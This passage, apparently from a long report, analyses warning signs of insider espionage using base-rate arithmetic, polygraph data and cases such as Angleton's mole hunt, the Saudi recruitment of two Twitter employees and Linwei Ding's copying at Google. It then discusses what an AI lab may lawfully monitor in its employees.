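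Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 50% ÷ 5% = 10. Before anyone looks for the sign, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 2 to 4,998, or 1 to 2,499. If the employee shows the sign, the odds rise tenfold, to about 1 to 250.

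If the signs are independent, a second and a third sign of the same strength each multiply the odds by 10 again. The table shows the results if the firm flags only people who show all the signs.

| Signs required | Innocent people flagged, on average | Spies flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is a spy | Chance of missing both spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 250 | 1 | 0.4% | 25% |
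| Two | 12.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 56% |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.25 | 29% | 77% |

Even an employee who shows all three signs is probably innocent. Once the firm has narrowed its list to almost nobody, it will usually have missed both spies.

One sign alone would make a flagged person more likely guilty than innocent only if fewer than one in 5,000 innocent employees showed it. If one in 1,000 did, the sign would flag five innocent people for each spy. The third step of the argument therefore holds even for signs that are quite unusual among loyal staff, which matters because nobody has measured how common most of the signs are.

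### Signs that go together

The multiplication works only if the signs are independent within each group. Innocent employees who show one sign must be no more likely than other innocent employees to show another, and the same must be true among spies.

Debt, divorce and drinking are related. Divorce costs money, and drinking may lead to a divorce or follow one. Wilder describes the same pattern in people with difficult personalities, who tend to have job losses, family trouble and money trouble more often than other people, with each problem making the others worse.

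If 25% of the innocent employees who show the first sign also show the second, instead of 5%, and the rate among spies stays at 50%, the second sign only doubles the odds that a person is a spy. The chance that a person with both signs is a spy is then 0.8% instead of 4%. The signs may also go together among spies. If 75% of the spies with the first sign show the second, the chance rises to 1.2%. If innocent people with the first two signs are as likely as spies with those signs to show the third, the third doesn't change the chance that a person is a spy.

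A divorce, an overdue loan and a drink-driving charge from the same bad year probably share a cause, so together they are closer to one sign than to three. Signs with unrelated innocent causes add more evidence. Few honest people would have both an unexplained bank deposit and an unreported meeting with a foreign official, as Aldrich Ames did. But it is easy to mistake related signs for independent ones. A promotion, for example, can bring an employee both more money and a sudden interest in new files.

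### The polygraph calculation

The best-known calculation of this kind, in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An agency can set the test to fail people on weaker reactions, which catches more spies, or only on strong ones, which spares more loyal staff.

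| Setting | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass | Others who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 5% |

With the sensitive setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without a test would classify about 99.9% correctly.

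Passing the strict test is also very weak evidence of innocence, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. The CIA investigators who put the Ames inquiry on hold after he passed gave the result far more weight than such a small change would justify.

Real screening is probably less accurate than the table suggests. The National Research Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, most of them mock crimes. People in such experiments know exactly what they are lying about and have little to lose. Screening questions are much vaguer, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest engineer might react because she half remembers saying too much at a conference. The council also cited evidence that truthful people may react the way liars are expected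 to if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think them guilty.

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, but agencies kept using it. In February 2009, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* still listed options for that department's programme that ranged from expanding it to abolishing it.

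Private firms also used polygraphs widely until Congress restricted the practice. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 workers a year had suffered for wrongly failing one. That figure comes from a political debate and could be well off, but such widespread testing would certainly have produced many false alarms.

### Why studies of caught spies cannot settle it

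The PERSEREC studies had no comparison group, so they cannot supply the false-alarm rates that the calculation needs. In the 2019 study, 14% of the offenders drank too much. If 14% of honest employees also do, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and drinking is useless as a sign of spying.

Even the hit rates are doubtful, because researchers knew that everyone they studied was guilty. Jaros and colleagues recorded "concerning interests", such as surveillance technology or anti-government protests, for 12 of their 83 offenders, and behaviour that cast doubt on a person's judgement or reliability for 16. Both people who coded each case knew the outcome, and that knowledge can make an odd hobby look sinister when nobody would mention it in a loyal engineer's file.

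Wilder's account of Jonathan Pollard, the Navy analyst who spied for Israel, mentions bounced rent cheques, an overdue loan, drug use at parties, quarrels with co-workers and an anonymous call about an altercation in Georgetown. Investigators put together a full picture of his life because he was a spy, and nobody has checked the other analysts in his building for similar problems. Wilder warns that case studies can mislead in this way, and that they can neglect failings in the organisation by concentrating on the spy.

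Leaving out uncaught spies distorts the hit rates, as it does the figures on reporting. If 10% of all spies spend freely, and they are caught three times as often as other spies, then 25% of caught spies will be free spenders. The hit rate could instead be too low for a sign that helps spies escape notice, such as a perfect record of reporting foreign travel.

Nobody seems to have published the study that would settle the matter, a comparison of known spies with ordinary employees in similar jobs. The nearest attempts fall well short of it:

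- Herbig sets some traits beside trends in the general population. Of the Americans who began spying since 1990 and whose marital status is known, 15% were separated or divorced, up from 6% among those who began before 1980. Divorce became more common among other Americans too, so the rise may have nothing to do with espionage.
- After Ames's arrest the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees, which is just the sort of sample a comparison needs. As Wilder describes it, though, the survey asked for their opinions on security. They ranked emotional instability linked to ambition, anger and loneliness as the greatest vulnerability. This is evidence of what CIA staff believed about spies, and it doesn't show how many of the staff were angry or lonely themselves.
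- The pilot test of the critical-path model included employees in good standing but gave only average scores.

An agency could do a proper study by matching each known spy with four colleagues of similar age, rank and access, and taking everyone's files as they stood before the spy came under suspicion. Researchers who did not know which files belonged to spies could then count the signs. Wilder is right that there are too few spies to build a statistical model that predicts who will become one, but measuring a single sign is easier. If 25% of spies and 10% of colleagues showed a sign, researchers with files on 83 spies and 332 colleagues would detect the difference about nine times in ten.

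The gaps that Dickerhoof and colleagues found in the Defense Department's security records would be a bigger obstacle. Suppose 20% of both spies and loyal employees have a reportable problem. If the files record only a tenth of the loyal employees' problems, but investigators find all of the spies' problems, such problems will seem ten times as common among spies. To avoid this, the researchers would have to use only what was on file for both groups before any arrest, or investigate the loyal employees just as thoroughly, which few of those employees would welcome.

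### What mistaken suspicion has cost

The National Research Council points out that an agency with a long list of suspects has two bad options. It can stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal people, or it can spend a great deal of time and money investigating every suspect. American agencies have done both.

In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected and told the CIA that it had a traitor who had served in Germany, used the code name Sasha and had a surname beginning with K. James Angleton, the agency's head of counterintelligence, believed him, and the search for Soviet spies lasted about a decade. Peter Karlow, a technical officer, fitted the description because he had worked in Germany and his family had once had a Russian-sounding name. The CIA forced him out in 1963. It posted Paul Garbler, who had been its first station chief in Moscow, to Trinidad. Richard Kovich,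 whose surname also began with K, stopped getting promotions.

The hunt put dozens of officers under suspicion but found no Soviet spy among the agency's staff. It also badly damaged the CIA's work against the Soviet Union, because Angleton's staff suspected new sources as well. The agency confined Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years before it accepted that he was genuine. Angleton lost his job in December 1974. Congress later passed a law allowing the CIA to compensate employees it had wronged, and Karlow, Garbler and Kovich received money.

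Throughout Angleton's hunt, Larry Wu-tai Chin was passing documents to China from inside the CIA, but he didn't fit the description of the spy Angleton was looking for. The hunt may also have made the CIA slower to catch Ames, since officers who remembered it had good reason not to want another.

In 1995 American officials concluded that China had obtained secret information about the W-88, a US nuclear warhead. Investigators came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and had travelled to China. A Justice Department review later criticised them for focusing on him and neglecting the many other people and places that could have been the source. Energy Department examiners judged that he passed a polygraph in December 1998, but FBI specialists disagreed, and the bureau said he failed a second test a few weeks later.

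Lee had shown warning signs. He had not reported that Chinese weapons scientists questioned him in a Beijing hotel room in 1988, and investigators found that he had copied a large quantity of nuclear weapons codes onto an unsecured computer system and portable tapes. These breaches were serious enough to justify Los Alamos dismissing him, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement awaiting trial on 59 counts, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information in September 2000. The judge apologised for the way the government had held him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press.

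His case is harder to classify than Karlow's because the signs correctly identified a man who had broken security rules. The mistake was to treat this as proof that he had given China the warhead design.

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors brought some real spying cases, including one in which a Chinese intelligence officer was convicted. But they also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese positions or funding from the US agencies that paid for their research, and several of these cases failed.

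The FBI investigated Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years before prosecutors charged him in 2020, though not with spying. The jury deadlocked, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest because they could no longer prove it. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but the trial judge threw out most of the verdict and an appeals court reversed the rest in 2024.

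The warning sign in these cases was an undeclared foreign tie. Such ties are common among academics because they collaborate abroad and the disclosure rules were often unclear. When the department ended the programme, it denied that bias had driven the prosecutions but conceded that grouping the cases together had created a harmful impression that it applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China.

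HSToday lists the reasoning errors behind false reports about colleagues, such as dwelling on negative events, ignoring favourable evidence and failing to consider more plausible explanations. Trained investigators made the same mistakes in these cases, as they did when they pursued Brian Kelley for Robert Hanssen's crimes. Nearly all of the cases began with a person who seemed to fit a description, which may have contributed to the mistakes.

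### What the signs can still do

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest, because a warning sign can help an organisation decide where to look first even though it can rarely show that a particular person is a spy. In the invented firm, the 251 employees whom the sign flags include one spy on average, while 251 employees picked at random would include a spy about one time in ten.

Some would argue that a spy can do enough harm to justify 250 false alarms. Baweja and colleagues make a similar point about psychological screening, which is expensive, though a missed attack may cost more. Whether the false alarms are justified depends on what happens to the 250 people flagged. If they each face a hostile interview or lose access for months, the firm will lose good people and the rest will learn to hide their problems.

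A quick first check could clear most of the innocent people. Suppose an analyst spends 20 minutes on each flagged person, checking whether a trip was declared or whether a project explains the late nights. The whole list would take about two weeks. If the check clears 90% of the innocent people and wrongly clears 20% of the spies, about 25 innocent people remain, and each remaining person's chance of being a spy rises from 0.4% to 3%. That is still far too low for an accusation, but a firm could examine 25 people carefully and discreetly.

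Screening in stages is common in other fields. Baweja and colleagues describe how the US aviation authority gives every air traffic control candidate a personality questionnaire and sends only those who score above a threshold for a further test and perhaps an interview. They recommend that any wider psychological screening in the Defense Department begin with the riskiest jobs. For finding spies, the case for screening in stages rests mostly on theory. The National Research Council saw good reasons to expect that combining methods would help, but found no serious research on it. It also pointed out that doctors can follow a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, while no such test exists to follow a polygraph.

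Checking people in the riskiest jobs first helps because it raises the base rate of spies among those checked. If both spies in the invented firm are among the 500 people with access to its most valuable data, checking only those 500 for a single sign would flag about 25 innocent people and one spy. A flagged person would then have about a 4% chance of being a spy, about the same as if the firm checked everyone and required two signs, but the firm would miss fewer spies.

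A short list of people with access to something that leaked helps even more, as in the Ames and Montes cases. If one person on a list of 40 is a spy, someone on it who shows the two signs has a 72% chance of being that spy, compared with 4% in the whole firm. If there is an even chance that the spy is not on the list, the 72% falls to 56%, and someone on the list may still look like the obvious suspect. The FBI made this mistake when it looked only at the CIA for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, an FBI agent.

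Evidence in a person's favour should count too. MITRE's *Accounting for Protective Factors in Screening, Vetting, and Insider Threat Decision-Making* notes that vetting officials mostly use favourable information to excuse a problem they have already found, and proposes using it to decide which cases to examine first. In Bayes' rule, such information has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds that the person is a spy. It works best when a spy would find it hard to fake, as with a bank record that fully explains a new house. Outward respectability is a poor choice because Hanssen, who was a spy, went to Mass every day.

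A flag can also lead to an offer of help. *The Security Net Safety Net and Stakeholder Net for Countering Insider Threat*, an article about PERSEREC's research, argues that a security programme should also identify employees who have slipped because of drink, stress or a toxic supervisor, and rehabilitate them where it can.

Checks may deter people from spying even if they seldom catch anyone. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value in discouraging violations and prompting confessions. That value depends on employees believing that the test works, so it shrinks as they learn how often it fails. Managers may also believe the test works and relax other precautions as a result.

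Deterrence also depends on what a would-be spy thinks of his own abilities. Jim Nicholson was a CIA officer whose career seemed to be going well, though he privately felt humiliated at having no savings. According to Wilder, Ames's arrest in 1994 prompted Nicholson to start spying for Russia, because Nicholson had noticed how long Ames lasted and how much he earned, and thought he could do better.

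## Recruited and suspected employees at technology companies

Nearly all the spies described so far had a government clearance, but most employees of technology companies have no clearance and no duty to report foreign friends or trips. Their work may still interest a foreign government just as much.

### Three kinds of case

News reports often call an engineer a spy when he leaves with secret files and has some link to another country. He may have done one of three quite different things:

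- worked for a foreign state
- built a business that a foreign state might support
- taken secrets to a rival company

Strictly speaking, an employee is recruited only if they work for a foreign state. American law makes similar distinctions. It is a crime to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without first notifying the Attorney General, even if the person passes on no secrets. Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, and it carries up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary theft of trade secrets does not have to involve a foreign state and carries up to 10 years.

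A judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars, to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google as he left for Uber, as Rosenblatt (2020) reported in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. In August 2025 the AI developer xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI.

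Some cases are harder to classify. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors said he had applied to Chinese talent programmes over several years, but also that he copied many of the files after accepting a job with a competitor.

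An engineer who moves chip designs to a private account may leave the same log entries whether the designs are meant for a foreign ministry, an investor or a new employer. The company has good reason to stop the copying in any case, and can try to work out the motive afterwards.

### How Saudi Arabia reached two Twitter employees

Saudi Arabia's use of Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah at Twitter is the clearest public case of a foreign state using a technology company's employees. *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), an FBI agent's sworn statement, sets out the allegations against both men. The US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) reprints rulings from Abouammo's trial and appeal. No court has tested the evidence against Alzabarah, who fled.

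Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013 to manage its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, and his job included looking after influential people there. Like Aldrich Ames, he had a professional reason to meet the people who later paid him.

In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of the visitors was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Binasaker soon asked for help getting the prince's Twitter account a verification badge, which would confirm that the account was his. This was a routine request for someone in Abouammo's job.

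In December the two men met in London and talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. Binasaker also gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, though Twitter did not let employees accept gifts worth more than $100. Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000.

About a week later Abouammo looked up the email address behind the account. He viewed the account's private details on seven days between 12 December and 24 February. Binasaker sent him a dossier on @mujtahidd in January and wired $100,000 in February to a new bank account in Beirut in the name of Abouammo's father.

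Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015 and moved to Seattle, later telling the FBI that one reason was "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts. But he kept passing their requests to his former colleagues, and Binasaker sent him another $100,000 that July and again in January 2016. After the July payment, Abouammo asked Binasaker, "Need anything from Twitter?"

By then Binasaker had a better source, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running and had come to the United States on a Saudi scholarship. Abouammo had introduced them. In February 2015 Ahmed Almutairi, a go-between who ran a Saudi social media company, had dinner with Alzabarah and posted a photograph of the two of them on Twitter, saying that Alzabarah was the only Saudi who worked at the company. On 14 May Alzabarah flew to the Washington area for less than 12 hours to meet Binasaker, who was there with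 an official Saudi delegation.

Wu describes no payment to Alzabarah, so a search for unexplained wealth would probably have missed him. In notes kept in his Apple account, Alzabarah mentioned reward money, but also a permanent job, help with a problem his father had, and the credit he thought he deserved. He wrote that the issue was "not purely financial".

### Six thousand accounts

On 21 May 2015, a week after his trip, Alzabarah opened users' private data for the first time in nearly three months. By 18 November he had looked up more than 6,000 accounts, about 5,500 of them on a single day in June. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for data on at least 33 of the accounts.

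On 6 June he looked up four accounts in half an hour. About five hours later Binasaker saved a note describing the same four users. The note included one user's last login time, which was earlier that day, so the information could not have come from Twitter's replies to the Saudi police.

Twitter recorded these lookups, so security staff could have seen them. Twitter staff told the FBI that neither man needed the data for his work. Abouammo's lookups would still have been hard to pick out because he viewed very few accounts. Media managers also had the lookup tool to handle verification requests and complaints about impostors, and one account he checked had been impersonating a Saudi official.

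Alzabarah's warning signs were much easier to spot. He was an engineer who normally looked up no accounts, but he looked up thousands in a day, which even a crude comparison with his past behaviour would have flagged. He continued during a month's leave in Saudi Arabia that Twitter had approved.

Twitter also missed a more specific clue. In late September @mujtahidd complained that someone had hacked his account, and Twitter agreed that it appeared compromised. Alzabarah had opened the account's data on the day of the reported hack and the day before. If Twitter had checked which employees had recently viewed the account, it could have found him two months sooner. He moved up to a senior engineering grade in early November. In another note he thanked Binasaker for his support and said he was even prouder of their work together.

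Twitter tightened access to user data after December 2015. But Peiter Zatko, its head of security from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that insider threats there were "virtually unmonitored". Although this is only an allegation about a later period, it suggests that the company had not fully solved the problem.

### The confrontation and the flight

Twitter's executives first learned of the plot in late 2015, when Western intelligence officials told them that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah, according to a New York Times investigation excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis' Image Makers*.

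Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December. He admitted looking at the data without permission but said he had done it out of curiosity. The company put him on leave, took his work laptop and escorted him out.

He left the building at 4:29 in the afternoon and tried to call Almutairi a minute later. That evening FBI agents watched an associate drive him around near his home, and phone records show a flurry of calls involving the associate, Binasaker and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. At about seven the next morning Alzabarah, his wife and his daughter flew to Los Angeles. They waited there for more than six hours before leaving for Saudi Arabia, and he resigned by email from the plane.

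The reason the agents let him leave is not public. They may not have had enough evidence to arrest him, since prosecutors did not charge him until November 2019. By confronting him, Twitter ended his access to the data but also warned him that he was in trouble. A company that suspects a foreign state is involved would do better to agree on the timing with the FBI before confronting an employee, as Twitter may have done.

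Twitter's inquiry found no evidence that Alzabarah had given data to the Saudis, according to Engadget's *Saudi Arabia groomed Twitter employee for spying* (2018). The best evidence was in Binasaker's email account and Alzabarah's private notes, which the FBI needed a court's approval to search. But Alzabarah's messages to his wife about the Washington trip were on the laptop Twitter had taken.

Within a month Alzabarah was working for Binasaker in Saudi Arabia, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media. Twitter sent safety warnings to dozens of the users Alzabarah had looked up. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account. The appeals court did not say in its summary whether either employee had exposed him.

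### Abouammo's conviction and appeal

FBI agents visited Abouammo in Seattle in October 2018. He told them that the watch was "plasticky" and worth about $500, and that Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting. When they asked for proof, he went upstairs and made a false invoice while they waited. The file's metadata showed when he created it.

In August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on user data, because the FBI never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker. But the judge thought the circumstantial evidence was significant, and sentenced him to 42 months in prison. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld all six convictions but threw out the sentence. The US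 Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a new sentencing hearing for June 2025.

In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit on the false invoice charge. Abouammo had made the invoice in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried that charge there instead of in San Francisco. The decision did not affect his other five convictions, and the case has gone back to the Ninth Circuit.

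### Linwei Ding's copying at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer working on the data centres that train its large AI models. He began copying files in the spring of 2022, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* describes his method:

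1. He copied text from internal Google documents into the notes application on his work laptop.
2. He turned the notes into PDF files.
3. He uploaded the PDFs to a personal cloud account.

Over about a year, the engineer transferred 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages. Some contained blueprints for the chips Google designs so it can buy fewer from Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

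The total is large but averages only about five documents per working day. Prosecutors said using the notes application helped Ding avoid detection because the file that left the laptop was a new PDF, not a Google file. His lawyers said the copies were personal notes to help him remember his own work, according to The Wire China. If much of the material did come from his own work, Google's Facade detector was poorly suited to catching him.

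Ding also hid two business ties in China. He negotiated to become chief technology officer of the start-up that was trying to hire him. In 2023 he founded his own AI company, Zhisuan, and became its chief executive while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

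### What raised the alarm

According to prosecutors' March 2024 indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files to a personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave the company. He signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession, but he did not mention the earlier uploads.

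Later that month he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks afterwards. Google learned only after that, at the end of December, that he had presented Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing in November. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found that he had been copying files for a year.

Security footage then showed that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his office in December to make it look as if he were at work while he was in China. By early December, Google therefore had records of badge scans in California and uploads from China, which contradicted each other. Either record could have had an innocent explanation, but together they were hard to explain, and Google could have compared them without judging his character.

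Google's best chance to stop Ding was the interview in early December. If it had searched his older records then, it could have found the copying before he moved the files to his own computer. It apparently treated the new uploads as a limited breach, much as the FBI first treated Leandro Aragoncillo's searches. The mistake was understandable, because some honest engineers also keep copies of their work. But Ding's explanation was easy to test, and he used the time after the interview to protect himself, as Alzabarah had.

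### Theft without proof of espionage

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the material to benefit China.

On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside the espionage verdicts and acquitted Ding on all seven counts, but let the theft convictions stand. The espionage counts failed because prosecutors had based the theft on copying that ended in April 2023, while their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 or later. Late that year, for example, he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he would help China gain internationally competitive computing power.

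Even that evidence did not suggest that a handler was directing him. Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. At most, Chhabria found, Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

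On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing.

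In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups, along with three related entities. Two months after the acquittal, VOA Chinese still described Ding as convicted of espionage. He is better described as a thief who was building a business and hoped for state support.

His lawyers argued that people in Silicon Valley commonly plan their own companies before leaving their employers, as he had. Many engineers do this, so a secret side business is weak evidence of theft and even weaker evidence of spying. Converting more than a thousand internal documents into PDFs and uploading them to a private account is far less common, which makes it stronger evidence of theft.

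### How the signs worked in these cases

The table applies the four questions to each familiar warning sign. It leaves out Levandowski and Li because nobody accused either man of working for a foreign state. "Noticed" means the company noticed while the person still worked there.

| Sign | Abouammo | Alzabarah | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden foreign contacts | Present; hard to tell from his job; not known to have been noticed | Present; partly visible in a public photograph; noticed after an outside warning; acted on | Present; visible at a Beijing conference; noticed about five weeks later; acted on |
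| Unexplained money | Present; partly visible when he advertised the watch; not known to have been noticed | None known | None known |
| Unusual access to data | Present; visible in logs; not known to have been noticed | Present; visible in logs; noticed after about six months; acted on | Present; visible in logs; partly noticed after about 19 months; fully acted on only weeks later |
| Change in attitude | None known | None known | None known |

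## What a private AI lab can lawfully and usefully watch

Foreign intelligence services may want an AI lab's secrets as badly as they want military plans, but legally the lab is an ordinary employer. It cannot look into its employees' bank accounts or compare their travel reports with border records, but it can set conditions of employment, record what happens on its own computers and decide who has access to its model weights. Most leading American labs are based in California, where state law gives employees more protection than federal law does.

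### Foreign contacts

A lab knows where its employees studied and which of them need visas. It learns about their other foreign ties mostly from what they choose to mention. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad or had studied abroad. Even if every recruited employee had such a background, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.4. Treating a foreign background as a warning sign would put most of the research staff under suspicion and barely raise the odds that any one of them had been recruited.

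Singling out Chinese engineers would usually be illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers with 15 or more staff to treat people worse because of their national origin, which includes ancestry. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing, but it protects citizens, refugees and some permanent residents, not engineers on temporary visas. Both laws make exceptions for certain restrictions that the government imposes, for example through a security programme or a contract, but not for a manager's belief that Chinese engineers are risky.

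Export rules sometimes require a lab to consider an employee's nationality. If a lab in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, and the lab may need a licence. But nationality isn't always decisive, even under the rules on military technology. According to Just Security, for some transfers a company can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with their agents.

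A lab can also write a reporting duty into its contracts, provided that the duty is the same for everyone in the same kind of job. A short version might cover:

- any approach from someone who offers money or favours for non-public information
- any outside job, directorship or company
- any continuing relationship with a foreign official

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with security staff from several labs, proposes five levels of access. Employees would start reporting foreign contacts at the third level and travel at the fourth.

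The second item is probably the most useful. A hidden company is much rarer than a foreign friend, and Linwei Ding would have had to lie to hide his. The lab would also have grounds to act on the lie without deciding whether a foreign government was involved.

### Wealth and debt

Unexplained wealth is a poor warning sign where employees own valuable shares, so a colleague's new house in San Francisco is almost no evidence of recruitment. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI staff had sold $6.6 billion of stock. Split equally among 3,000 people, that would be $2.2 million each, close to the roughly $2.5 million that Moscow paid Aldrich Ames over nine years.

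The lab knows who has sold shares, so it can often explain an employee's wealth without asking. Wealth is a stronger warning sign in people who own no shares, such as contractors who service the computers, but the lab knows less about their finances.

Debt is easier to check, within limits. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lab that wants a credit or background report from an outside agency must tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. Before it rejects or dismisses anyone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. California bans employers from using credit reports for most jobs but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, so a lab could probably check people who handle model weights, but not a receptionist. Debt is common among honest people, so the check would be more useful for offering help than for finding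 spies.

Another California law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, covers outside reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a job candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

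These notice rules are an obstacle to routine screening, but less of one once an employer has a specific suspicion. The California law exempts reports that an employer seeks because of suspected misconduct. The federal act has a similar exemption, but an employer who punishes someone based on such a report must afterwards give them a summary of it.

### Grievance and dissent

Labs can see a lot of discontent because their employees argue in company chat channels, but acting on it is legally risky. The National Labor Relations Act protects most non-managers who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and an employer can break the law just by spying on that activity. The Act clearly covers a joint complaint about working hours, but it is less clear whether it covers a petition about the danger a new model poses to the public.

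California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report their concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees in other jobs have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

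The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report a suspected violation of law. A safety researcher who sends internal test results to the attorney general under this protection might set off the same alert as a thief. Whoever investigates the alert should get legal advice before confronting the researcher, and should not report to the manager the researcher is complaining about.

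An employee's dissent can even be a warning about espionage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had earlier received a warning after sending the board a memo about the company's weak protection against foreign espionage. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Either way, a programme that scored employees for discontent would have counted such a memo against its author.

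Angry emails did not separate attackers from harmless complainers even in a small test, so a lab loses little by not monitoring attitude. It should not monitor mental health either, because the Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to ask current employees medical questions only when the questions relate to the job and the business needs the answers.

### Access to data

Data access is the sign a lab can see best and act on most safely. Federal law generally lets employers monitor their own systems, especially when employees have agreed to it. California's privacy act, which has fully covered employees' data since January 2023, requires larger companies to tell staff what they collect and why, and to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. State regulations that take effect in January 2027 add duties when software replaces human judgement in decisions such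 as firing. An anomaly detector should therefore flag cases for a person to decide.

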